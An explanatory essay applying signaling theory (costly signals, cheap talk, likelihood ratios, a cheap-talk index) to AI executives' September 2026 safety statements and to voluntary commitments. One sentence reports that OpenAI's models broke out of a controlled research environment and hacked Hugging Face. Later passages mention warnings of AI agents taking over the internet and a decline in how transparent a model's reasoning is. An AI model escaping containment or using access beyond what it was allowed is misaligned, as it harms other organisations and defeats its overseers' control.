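# Cheap talk and costly signals in AI executives' safety claims

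## How signaling theory tells when a claim can be believed

Signaling theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies situations in which one party knows something, another needs to know it, and the first has a reason to lie. For example, job applicants know better than employers how well they will work. Similarly, companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) know better than outsiders how much they would give up to keep their systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or a loss of human control.

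Executives at AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often say that safety is a priority. Outsiders cannot attend the meetings where companies weigh safety against launch dates, so they have to judge from what the companies say and do in public. They can use signaling theory to do this without knowing what executives privately think, by considering how much a company that did not mean it would have lost by saying or doing the same thing.

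In signaling theory, the sender is the party with inside knowledge, here an AI company or the executive who speaks for it, and the receiver is whoever draws conclusions. A signal is a statement or act by the sender that may change what the receiver believes. The sender's type is the hidden trait the receiver wants to know about, in this case how much the company would give up for safety. Real companies fall along a scale, but it is simpler to begin with two types, careful and careless.

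A safety claim reaches many receivers at once. Recruits are deciding where to work, customers what to buy, investors where to put their money, and regulators how closely to supervise the company. Rivals want to know whether they can be careful without falling behind, and foreign governments want to know whether the company's work threatens them. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock (2023) criticizes writing on AI ethics for largely ignoring who receives a signal and how. Receivers can interpret the same announcement differently. For example, a warning that the next model may be dangerous could reassure a regulator and unsettle a customer. Companies also can't choose which of their acts count as signals, since outsiders can draw conclusions from anything they see.

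The credibility of a company's safety claims affects rivals and foreign governments as well as the company's own image. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that if developers cannot credibly show that they pose no threat, others will cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind.

### Spence's job market

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. In his example, a poor worker's output is worth 1 and a good worker's is worth 2. Either can get an education before being hired, which in the model does not affect output. An amount *y* of education costs the poor worker *y* but the good worker only *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money.

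Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. The poor worker will not get that education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so *y\** has to be above 1. The good worker will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** has to be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 will therefore be met only by the good worker. The employer keeps the rule because what each worker later produces confirms it.

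The diploma works as a signal because education costs one worker more than the other. If it cost both the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from the diploma, however expensive it was.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that holds back a finished model. Suppose being believed brings any lab contracts, recruits and regulatory goodwill worth 10 units. Each month of delay costs a careful lab 3 units and a careless lab 6. Both lose sales, but the careful lab uses the time for tests it wanted to run anyway. If outsiders trust any lab that waits *d* months, the careless lab will choose not to wait only if 6*d* is more than 10, and the careful lab will wait only if 3*d* is less than 10. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart if the required delay is between 1.67 and 3.33 months. Both labs would wait out a shorter delay, and neither would wait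 out a longer one. The separating condition is that the signal must be worth its cost to a careful company but not to a careless one.

Any delay within that range would work. Spence found the same in his job market model, where infinitely many education requirements would work, some more wasteful than others. He also found that everyone can end up worse off than if nobody had signaled. Suppose half of all labs are careful, and outsiders who can't tell which ones give every lab half credit, worth 5. A careful lab that proves itself by waiting nets 10 − 3*d*, which is less than 5 for any delay long enough to work. It would have been better off with half credit, but once outsiders treat waiting as the mark of a careful lab, they no longer give half credit to a lab that doesn't wait.

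The condition fails when delay costs a lab little for a reason other than care. Suppose the careless lab is short of chips and could not have served many customers with the new model anyway. Waiting now costs it 2 a month instead of 6, so it will hold out for up to five months. The careless lab would then accept any delay that the careful lab would accept. Several companies have postponed releases, and whether a postponement is evidence of care depends on what else made it easy to wait.

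A costly signal can also fail because the careless lab has more to gain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, analyze this problem for governments, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that making a sacrifice up front is a poor way to do this, because an aggressive state gains more from winning trust than a restrained one does, and so will always make the same sacrifice. In the example of the two labs, suppose the careless one plans to exploit the trust it wins, which makes that trust worth 25 to it. It will then wait up to 4.17 months, and the careful lab will give up first.

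A signal can stop being informative when it no longer takes effort to produce. In *When trusted signals collapse*, Stafford describes research on what happens to a labor market when language models let anyone produce a well-written job application. Wages fall by 5%, somewhat fewer jobs find a worker, and low-ability applicants gain at the expense of high-ability ones.

Two features of Spence's job market do not fully apply to AI companies. First, Spence's employer soon learns how good each worker is and corrects any mistaken belief about what a diploma means. Outsiders may learn how careful an AI lab was only after something goes wrong, if at all, so they can misread its behavior for years. Second, Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and treated the cost of the signal as a substitute for one. A large AI company makes claims to the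 same audience every month, so it has a reputation to lose, which can make even its cheap talk somewhat more believable.

### How much a signal is worth

Few real signals separate careful companies from careless ones as cleanly as in the two-lab example. The likelihood ratio also works for imperfect signals. It is the probability that a careful company would send the signal divided by the probability that a careless one would. The receiver multiplies their prior odds that the company is careful by this ratio. If 80% of careful labs and 20% of careless labs would accept a certain delay, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If a lab accepts the delay, even odds that it is careful become 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

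A likelihood ratio of 1 means that careful and careless companies are equally likely to send the signal, so it is no evidence of care. If practically every AI company would declare that safety comes first, the ratio for that declaration is close to 1. This is true even when the speaker is sincere, because an insincere company would probably have said the same thing.

The conclusion also depends on how likely a person thought it was that the lab was careful before seeing the evidence. A skeptic who starts at one chance in ten, and then sees the same delay, ends up at about 31% instead of 80%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about the company. The percentages are always estimates, because nobody has a sample of labs already known to be careful from which to calculate them.

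### What words alone can convey

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, that nobody can check and that binds no one. An executive's remark that the company cares deeply about safety usually qualifies. Such remarks can tell listeners nothing. If a firm asked applicants how good they were, a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture points out, they would all say they were good. Yet people with different interests do learn from each other by talking, and *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), gives the standard explanation of how.

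In the simplest version of their model, the sender learns a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver hears a message and chooses an action *a*. The receiver wants *a* to equal *t*, and loses (*a* − *t*)². The sender wants *a* to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is a fixed positive amount called the bias, and loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². Both know *b*. For a safety claim, *t* could be how much trust a company deserves and *a* how much trust a regulator gives it. The company wants somewhat more trust than it deserves, though a company that deserves more also wants more.

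Complete honesty cannot last here. If the regulator took every report at face value, a company that deserved *t* would report *t* + *b*, and the regulator would learn not to believe the reports. There is also always an outcome, which economists call babbling, in which the messages mean nothing and the regulator ignores them.

Between these extremes, the company can truthfully report roughly where *t* lies. Suppose it has two messages, "low" and "high," with a dividing point at *x*. On hearing "low," the regulator knows only that *t* lies between 0 and *x*, and picks the middle, *x*/2. On hearing "high," it picks (1 + *x*)/2. The arrangement holds if a company at the dividing point is indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred action, *x* + *b*, must lie halfway between the regulator's two responses. Solving for *x* gives 1/2 − 2*b*. With a bias of *b* = 0.1, the dividing point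 is 0.3, and the regulator responds with 0.15 or 0.65. The dividing point falls to zero when *b* reaches 1/4, so two distinguishable messages are possible only if *b* is below 1/4.

A speaker can credibly make finer distinctions only when their interests are closer to the listener's. *Lecture 4*, a set of slides by the MIT economist Alexander Wolitzky (2024), gives the general rule for the dividing points, which makes each band 4*b* wider than the one below it, where *b* is the speaker's bias. A condition in Dean's *Cheap Talk* (2017) for the same set-up implies that three messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/12.

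The regulator learns more from "low" than from "high" because "low" covers less of the range. With a bias of 0.1, "high" covers 70% of the range, so many mediocre companies send it along with the excellent ones. If companies in the upper half of the range count as careful, every careful company says "high," but so do 40% of the careless ones, for a likelihood ratio of 2.5. With a bias of 0.2, 80% of the careless companies say "high" and the ratio drops to 1.25.

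All of this assumes a company that wants only a little more trust than it deserves, but many probably want as much as they can get. Wolitzky notes that if the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions, such as approval over refusal, no message can be informative. A sender with more than one thing to talk about can partly avoid this problem. In an example by the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, which Wolitzky presents, a seller with two goods cannot credibly praise both but can credibly say which is better. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a developer that calls its model more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology may deserve more belief than one that calls the model safe. However, Wolitzky doubts that such results would hold if the sender's preferences changed slightly.

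### Four ways for a signal to cost something

When talk is not enough, the sender has to put something at stake. Political scientists have studied how senders do this, mostly by looking at governments that threaten war. In 1997, James Fearon distinguished two methods, tying hands and sinking costs. Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in whether the sender bears the cost now or later and in whether that cost depends on the sender's later actions. Combining the two distinctions gives four mechanisms.

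In 2023 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in a report called *Decoding Intentions*.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word change the bill? | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it backs down | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | Up front | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
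| Installment cost | Later, often repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | Up front | Yes, later benefits can offset the price | Investment in more interpretable models |

Tying hands means making a public promise that carries a heavy penalty if broken. A sender that keeps the promise avoids the penalty, so this is the least burdensome mechanism for an honest company. It works only if somebody would notice a breach and punish it.

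A sunk cost is one that the sender pays up front and cannot recover. Signals that involve only sunk costs are rare. In Quek's example, building an American nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost, but the United States then has to guard and run the base, which he estimates at around $260 million a year. That upkeep is an installment cost, one that falls due repeatedly in the future. Some installment costs are practically unavoidable, as when closing a facility would cost more than running it, but others the sender can stop paying. An announced five-year budget for safety research is of the second kind, so it proves little unless a tied-hands promise backs it.

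A sender bears a reducible cost up front, but later benefits can offset it if the sender follows through. For example, bomb shelters reduce a government's losses in a war, so building them makes its threat to fight more believable. In CSET's AI example, a company invests in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand. A company that intends to look for faults recovers some of the money by finding them early, while one that never looks wastes it. Patell and Guest suggest a more direct version for governments, in which a state puts assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its word. They concede that this has little precedent.

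CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tying hands better than it fits building a testing facility, which costs the same whether or not the company later behaves well. It is more useful to define a costly signal broadly, as one that requires the sender to give up something now or lose something later if it backs down.

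Quek also tested how people react to the four mechanisms. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a short story in which one country threatens another with war over a piece of territory. He varied the mechanism and set the cost of the threat at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, only the high cost made the threat more believable than no cost at all. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. These results might matter to a company that hopes to impress the public with small sacrifices, although reading about imaginary countries is very different from judging an AI lab. The experiments also measured what people believed, not whether they were right to believe it, so a signal that persuaded them could still have a likelihood ratio of 1.

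### Why reassurance is expensive

An AI company that talks about safety is trying to convince others that its goals are compatible with theirs. Political scientists call this reassurance, and it appears to be harder than showing determination, as a government tries to do when it threatens war. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, starts from the point that a credible signal need be costly only to a dishonest sender. Threats often meet that standard, since a leader who stakes a reputation on fighting loses nothing if they do mean to fight. But the best-known signals of reassurance usually hurt even honest senders. A peaceful state that cuts its army, for example, becomes more exposed, if not to the country it wants to reassure then to a third one.

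An AI company that holds back a model loses ground to its competitors, however good its motives are. Yoder argues that if strong signals hurt honest senders too, many of them will send only weak ones, which dishonest senders can easily copy. The absence of a strong signal is therefore only modest evidence of carelessness, because the company may have cared about safety but decided that the signal would set it back too far.

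Tying hands, or making a promise that would bring punishment if broken, would avoid the problem because an honest leader loses nothing by it. But Yoder finds few pure cases of it in reassurance. Voters who distrust a foreign rival have little reason to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint toward it. In experiments he cites, the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them for broken assurances at all. A company's shareholders might be equally forgiving if it dropped a promise that had been holding back its products, though its staff and regulators might not be.

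Signals are also less reliable as evidence of later behavior. Rising powers have good reason to behave well while they are weak, so their good behavior is weak evidence of what they will do once they are strong. Patell and Guest add that an actor's type can change, because new people take over or the same people change their aims. If a lab made real sacrifices when it was small and needed goodwill, those sacrifices are better evidence of what it was like then than of what it will do with a dominant product and a different board.

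These arguments come from the study of states. Yoder bases his on mechanisms other scholars have described, and says that how often each one occurs is an empirical question. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries. An outsider can easily misjudge what a sacrifice meant to a company.

### Cost and checkability

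Under Spence's definition, a signal has to be something the receiver observes, so an expense the receiver cannot see is not a signal. Suppose a company really does devote a tenth of its computing power to safety research, but outsiders can see only its statement saying so. A company that had made no such sacrifice could publish the same statement.

The reverse case is information that is easy to release but hard to fake. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides on corporate reporting, distinguishes the two extremes by the cost of lying, which is zero in cheap talk and infinite in models of verifiable disclosure, meaning information that outsiders can check once the company releases it. In those models, a company can stay silent but cannot say anything false. The slides suggest that this is a fair approximation for 8-K reports, in which American companies announce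 major events. It is a poor one for managers' earnings forecasts, because the law shields those forecasts from much of the liability for being wrong.

A safety test that outsiders can repeat is closer to the filing, while a promise about future conduct is closer to the forecast. The repeatable test can be believed without a great sacrifice by the company, because a company whose model fails cannot credibly report a pass. Rosenstock calls the property that matters here fakeability, meaning how hard it is to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

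Whether a claim can be checked also depends on who is checking it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) borrows a distinction from contract theory between things nobody else can observe and things people can observe but a court or other enforcer cannot verify at reasonable cost. Much of what happens inside an AI company is probably of the second kind. Employees know whether managers overrode the safety team, but an outsider who hears about it may have no way to prove it. Claims that something does not exist are even harder to verify. Patell and Guest point out that to show a country has no dangerous AI system in secret, an inspector might have to track large amounts of computing power across its whole territory.

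CSET notes that openness conflicts with privacy and security. A company that let anyone inspect its models in full would also be helping competitors and thieves. Brundage suggests that full verifiability may be too high a bar for some purposes. A receiver can still learn something from evidence that falls short of proof, if a careless company would have found that evidence harder to produce.

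## What executives gain by talking about safety

On September 12, 2026, leaders of four American AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went first with a long essay. By evening, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). All four stood to gain from what they said, and some promised more than others.

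Musk wrote "Dario is right" on X. He promised nothing on behalf of SpaceXAI, so nobody could later accuse the company of breaking its word. His audience was mostly the AI industry, and if the companies ahead of his slow down, he has a better chance of catching up. He was also agreeing with a customer. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). Musk's record suggests that such endorsements predict little about what he will do. He signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026) and founded xAI the same year.

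Altman agreed with Amodei on the need "to pace the frontier" and said it had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks, as Gupta (2026) reports in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development*. He also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. His audience probably included his own staff and Congress. Three days earlier, Lehane (2026) had called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The company had a reason to look responsive, because in July its models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

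Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. He was speaking partly to governments. In July he had called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Google can probably afford to meet new standards more easily than a startup can. Amodei was also addressing rivals and governments, but he made one commitment that did not depend on them, which was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic.

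The four companies also shared a motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose. A careless company would want to avoid that as much as a careful one, so a bare endorsement is about equally likely from either. The four endorsements were also not independent, because three of the speakers were responding to the first.

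### The self-interest objection

People usually believe a statement more readily when it goes against the speaker's interests, as an AI executive's request for regulation seems to. President Trump found such requests suspicious and asked in posts why AI bosses would ever want to be regulated (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Critics have offered several answers to that question.

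A warning about a product can also advertise it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype, and warns that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. An investor could read that as a forecast of how powerful Anthropic's products will soon be. Global Times notes that the essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing that would raise $100 billion and value the company at around $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that Anthropic could also use the slowdown to present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership.

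The timing of a safety statement proves little by itself, because large AI companies are nearly always raising money or releasing something. OpenAI published a statement about building AI that benefits everyone on the same day it filed confidentially for its own public listing. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* says the timing made the statement read more like public relations. Three months later, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

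Talking about safety may also help executives by bringing in rules that raise rivals' costs. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. David Sacks, formerly Trump's lead adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Liu Dian of Fudan University similarly argues in Global Times that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and tests, while later entrants would struggle.

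Amodei replied to Sacks and others in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending. His reply is a good answer about startups, and anyone can check it in the bills. His reply does not cover large competitors, which would have to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows.

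Safety talk can also help a company hire. Skilled AI researchers are expensive, and if some will accept less money to work for a company they consider careful, sounding careful saves money. It may also keep existing staff from leaving. By late July 2026, more than 1,100 people, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of AI companies. However, employees see far more of a company than outsiders do, so a careless company would find it harder to keep fooling them. This motive therefore gives less reason for suspicion than the others.

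The last charge is that a slowdown protects whoever is ahead. Zhang calls the executives' appeal a way for front-runners to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". The charge fits Anthropic better than the other companies. If a slowdown simply locked in current positions, companies trailing Anthropic should have opposed it, yet three of them endorsed it. They may have hoped to catch up, feared harsher laws, or thought the danger was real.

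Global Times also argues that a company that believed in slowing down would act on that belief. It lists Anthropic's purchases of computing power, including deals worth $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Comparing words with conduct is the right test, but these purchases are weak evidence. Anthropic needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train new models, and Amodei proposed slowing down together with other companies. An honest company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors, so Anthropic might have kept buying chips whether or not it believed in slowing down.

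Executives can also use safety as a reason to go faster. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. If concern about safety can support either speeding up or slowing down, outsiders can infer little about which a company will do from an executive's stated concern.

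### Karpf's case against trusting a sincere executive

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says but objects that his concern about safety still comes second to commercial ambition. Karpf argues that Anthropic is winning the race and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it. He also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way. As evidence of its priorities, he points out that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

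Karpf is especially skeptical of the promise to admit outside evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator who earned a fifth as much for the same work would eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's fraud came to light.

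This criticism would apply even if everyone at Anthropic had good intentions. Changing who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them could partly answer it, though no such change could prove that an executive is sincere.

### Whether a motive makes a claim false

Someone who profits from a claim may still be right, but the motive affects how much a listener can learn from it. The likelihood ratio measures this effect. Suppose an executive would warn of a danger 90% of the time if it was real and 60% of the time if it was not, because the warning benefits the executive either way. The ratio is 1.5, so a listener who had put the chance of danger at 30% should raise it to about 39%. If a speaker with nothing to gain would also warn of a real danger 90% of the time, but would give a false alarm only 10% of the time when there was none, the ratio would be 9 and the same listener should go to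 about 79%.

Even the self-interested warning raised the listener's estimate of the danger a little. It would lower the estimate only if the executive were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. That is possible, since a company that found a serious fault in its own product might say less about risk than one that found nothing. But critics who infer from Anthropic's profits that AI is safe would need to show that its warnings followed this pattern.

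Outsiders can judge executives' claims about the world more easily than their claims about themselves. They can assess "AI could cause a catastrophe" using evidence that does not depend on the executive, but they have much less to go on when an executive says "We take safety seriously." Amodei's warning relied partly on the Hugging Face attack, which happened at a competitor and which outsiders have investigated. His motives therefore matter less to that part of his case than to the assurance that Anthropic has tried to put prudence over profit.

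A competitor's criticism can also be useful when others can check it. In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra showed a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google gains when customers doubt OpenAI, but the criticism was about a specific property of one model, so OpenAI or an independent tester could try to disprove it.

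The critics have interests too. The investor Gavin Baker, who accused Amodei of turning the public against AI, worries that this hostility makes business harder for AI companies. Global Times follows its attack on the American executives with praise for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with American products. The critics' motives, like Amodei's, matter little where readers can check their arguments.

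### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Defenders of the executives reply that some warnings are costly signals. On September 14, two days after the four statements, Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", as ABC News reports in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). An American AI company has much to lose from a president's hostility, and one that didn't care about safety would have had little reason to risk it. Amodei could have expected trouble, since Sacks and Baker had attacked him over similar warnings a month before. Grech argues that the essay was costly for Amodei while Musk's three words cost nothing. Grech also wrote on September 17 that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the idea since Trump's attack. Three days of silence is weak evidence, but it is consistent with their having endorsed the idea when doing so seemed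 to carry little risk.

Talking about safety can also hurt executives by worrying the public. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes a survey in which a majority of voters thought AI was advancing too quickly, and argues that the executives' own warnings helped create this mood. Competitors have tried to exploit that mood. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told her staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's positive message would win.

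The warnings do not seem to have done Anthropic much commercial damage. Its annual revenue pace had reached $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025, according to Kahn. Revenue might have grown faster without the warnings, but nobody can observe that. Amodei denies that warnings are the main cause of public hostility, which he attributes to a crisis of trust. If he is right, the warnings did Anthropic less harm than his defenders suppose, and so are weaker evidence of his sincerity.

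A view is more believable if the speaker held it before they could profit from it. Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon". In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Neither man had an AI model to sell at the time, so the charge that they invented the danger to advertise their products is weak.

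An early warning is weaker evidence of what the speaker would give up. Platformer lists several times OpenAI worked against regulation. The company lobbied against a California safety bill, which the governor then vetoed, and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm in many cases if it published safety reports. Altman may well have believed in the danger the whole time.

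Amodei's record is mixed by the same test. He has been concerned about AI risk for years, but he writes that slowing down made little sense when others proposed it in 2023. He came to support it when his company was in the lead. He says earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, while current models teach them a lot. That is plausible, but his older warnings don't make his call to slow down much more credible.

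### Why competitors may ignore a true warning

Suspicion of this kind can be dangerous if the warning is true. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, analyzes two competing labs. Each has a private system for detecting danger and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning has to consider whether its competitor is exaggerating to slow it down.

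The paper has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs that fear losing their position require too high a level of risk before they will act, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The second is that a lab can destroy trust in shared evidence by disclosing only the parts that make a warning look more severe.

A simple example, separate from the paper's model, shows how selective disclosure does this. Suppose each safety test gives an alarming result 50% of the time if a model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. One alarming result, honestly reported, has a likelihood ratio of 5. Now suppose the lab runs ten independent tests and shows its competitor only one alarming result. The chance of getting at least one is 99.9% for a dangerous model and 65% for a safe one, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. A competitor that began with a 20% estimate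 of danger would raise it to 56% after the honest report, but only to 28% after the selective one. If it needs an estimate of 50% before it will slow down, it will not slow down after the selective report.

The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when competitors are nearly able to verify the evidence themselves. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could vouch for a claim without releasing all the evidence behind it. He also cites a Cold War precedent in which American and Soviet scientists jointly tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

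The response to Amodei's essay resembled the model in some ways. Asked about his argument that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The essay also supported limits on chip exports to China, which made it easier for a Chinese reader to see its warning as a tactic.

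Better evidence of danger might not be enough to slow a race to build AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster could convince everyone that the danger is greater than they thought, but the reward for finishing first would remain. In that model, the disaster slows the race only if it leads to measures, such as liability rules, that change what the competitors stand to gain. Under some conditions, the modeled disaster speeds the race up.

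### Measuring cheap talk in climate reports

Researchers have tried to measure empty promises in another field where companies like to sound responsible. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*, built a cheap talk index for corporate climate reporting. They used ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate-related text, to find the commitments in each company's annual report and sort them into specific and non-specific ones. A specific commitment contains something numerical or quantifiable. The index is

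cheap talk index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments.

A company that makes ten climate commitments, seven of them vague, scores 0.7. Game theorists define cheap talk somewhat differently, but vagueness is a reasonable proxy for it because nobody can catch a company breaking a promise with no definite content.

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from companies in the MSCI World Index, a stock index of large companies in developed countries. Climate commitments increased by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while the ratio of non-specific to specific commitments rose by almost 80%. Among financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

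Bingler and colleagues also compared companies that took part in different climate initiatives. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary set of disclosure recommendations had more cheap talk. Those that investors had singled out for direct engagement through a program called Climate Action 100+ had roughly 4 to 6 percentage points less in the regressions. *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found that companies supporting the voluntary recommendations mostly reported climate information of little financial importance. These are correlations, but they suggest that pressure from investors who ask precise questions improves precision more than a general pledge of openness does.

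The evidence that vague companies also behave worse is less consistent. Companies with a higher index increased their total emissions faster from 2017 to 2020, but there was no significant relationship over the whole period from 2010 to 2020. Companies with more negative environmental news produced more cheap talk, perhaps to repair their reputations.

### Applying the index to AI

Altman's post of September 12 and Guo's statement of September 14 are short enough to score by hand. Scoring them is an exercise in using the method, and it cannot show how Chinese companies compare with American ones because Guo speaks for a government.

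Altman's post contains at most two commitments. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI "will do the same" as Anthropic in admitting evaluators. Neither includes a number or a date, so both are non-specific under the definition used for climate reports, and the index is 1. But outsiders could later check whether OpenAI admitted evaluators. If that is enough to make the second commitment specific, the index falls to 0.5. If, in addition, the remark about pacing is an opinion and not a commitment, the index is 0.

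According to Global Times, Guo urged every country and company to work together on AI that is open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone. If this counts as a commitment by China, it is a single non-specific one, and the index is 1. If it is only an appeal to others, the statement contains no commitments, and the index is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero.

Such large swings show that the method needs long documents and fixed coding rules. Annual reports also have legal force that posts on X generally lack, so the same wording can mean more in a report. Companies could improve their scores by making precise promises about trivial things, and Bingler and colleagues cite research showing that companies do adjust their wording when algorithms read it. A company that makes no promises gets no score, regardless of how careful it is.

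*Discourse vs emissions* (2025) identifies two further gaps in the climate work, which did not check for inconsistencies in what a company says or for companies copying one another. Copying matters for Altman's post because its most definite promise was to do what Anthropic had just announced. The index also does not account for what would happen if OpenAI broke that promise, so it would give the same score to a pledge that regulators could enforce and to one that OpenAI could drop unnoticed.

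## Public promises and the price of breaking them

A public promise constrains a company only if the company expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Suppose a lab could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it had promised, and there is a one in four chance that somebody would notice and punish it. On average, the lab gains by cheating unless the punishment would cost it at least $200 million.

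Let *G* be the gain from breaking a promise, *q* the chance of punishment and *L* the loss from punishment. The promise restrains a careless company only if *qL* is greater than *G*. If *qL* is small, careful and careless companies will both make the promise, so outsiders learn little from it.

### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on safety and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The government set no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the 16 companies kept these commitments.

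The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple met the fewest, with 13%.

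The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The study's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found poor security. Companies have good reason not to describe their defenses in detail, and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything.

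The scoring was generous in other ways. Companies got credit for a step in the right direction even if they also did something that worked against it. Many also got full marks on watermarking because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

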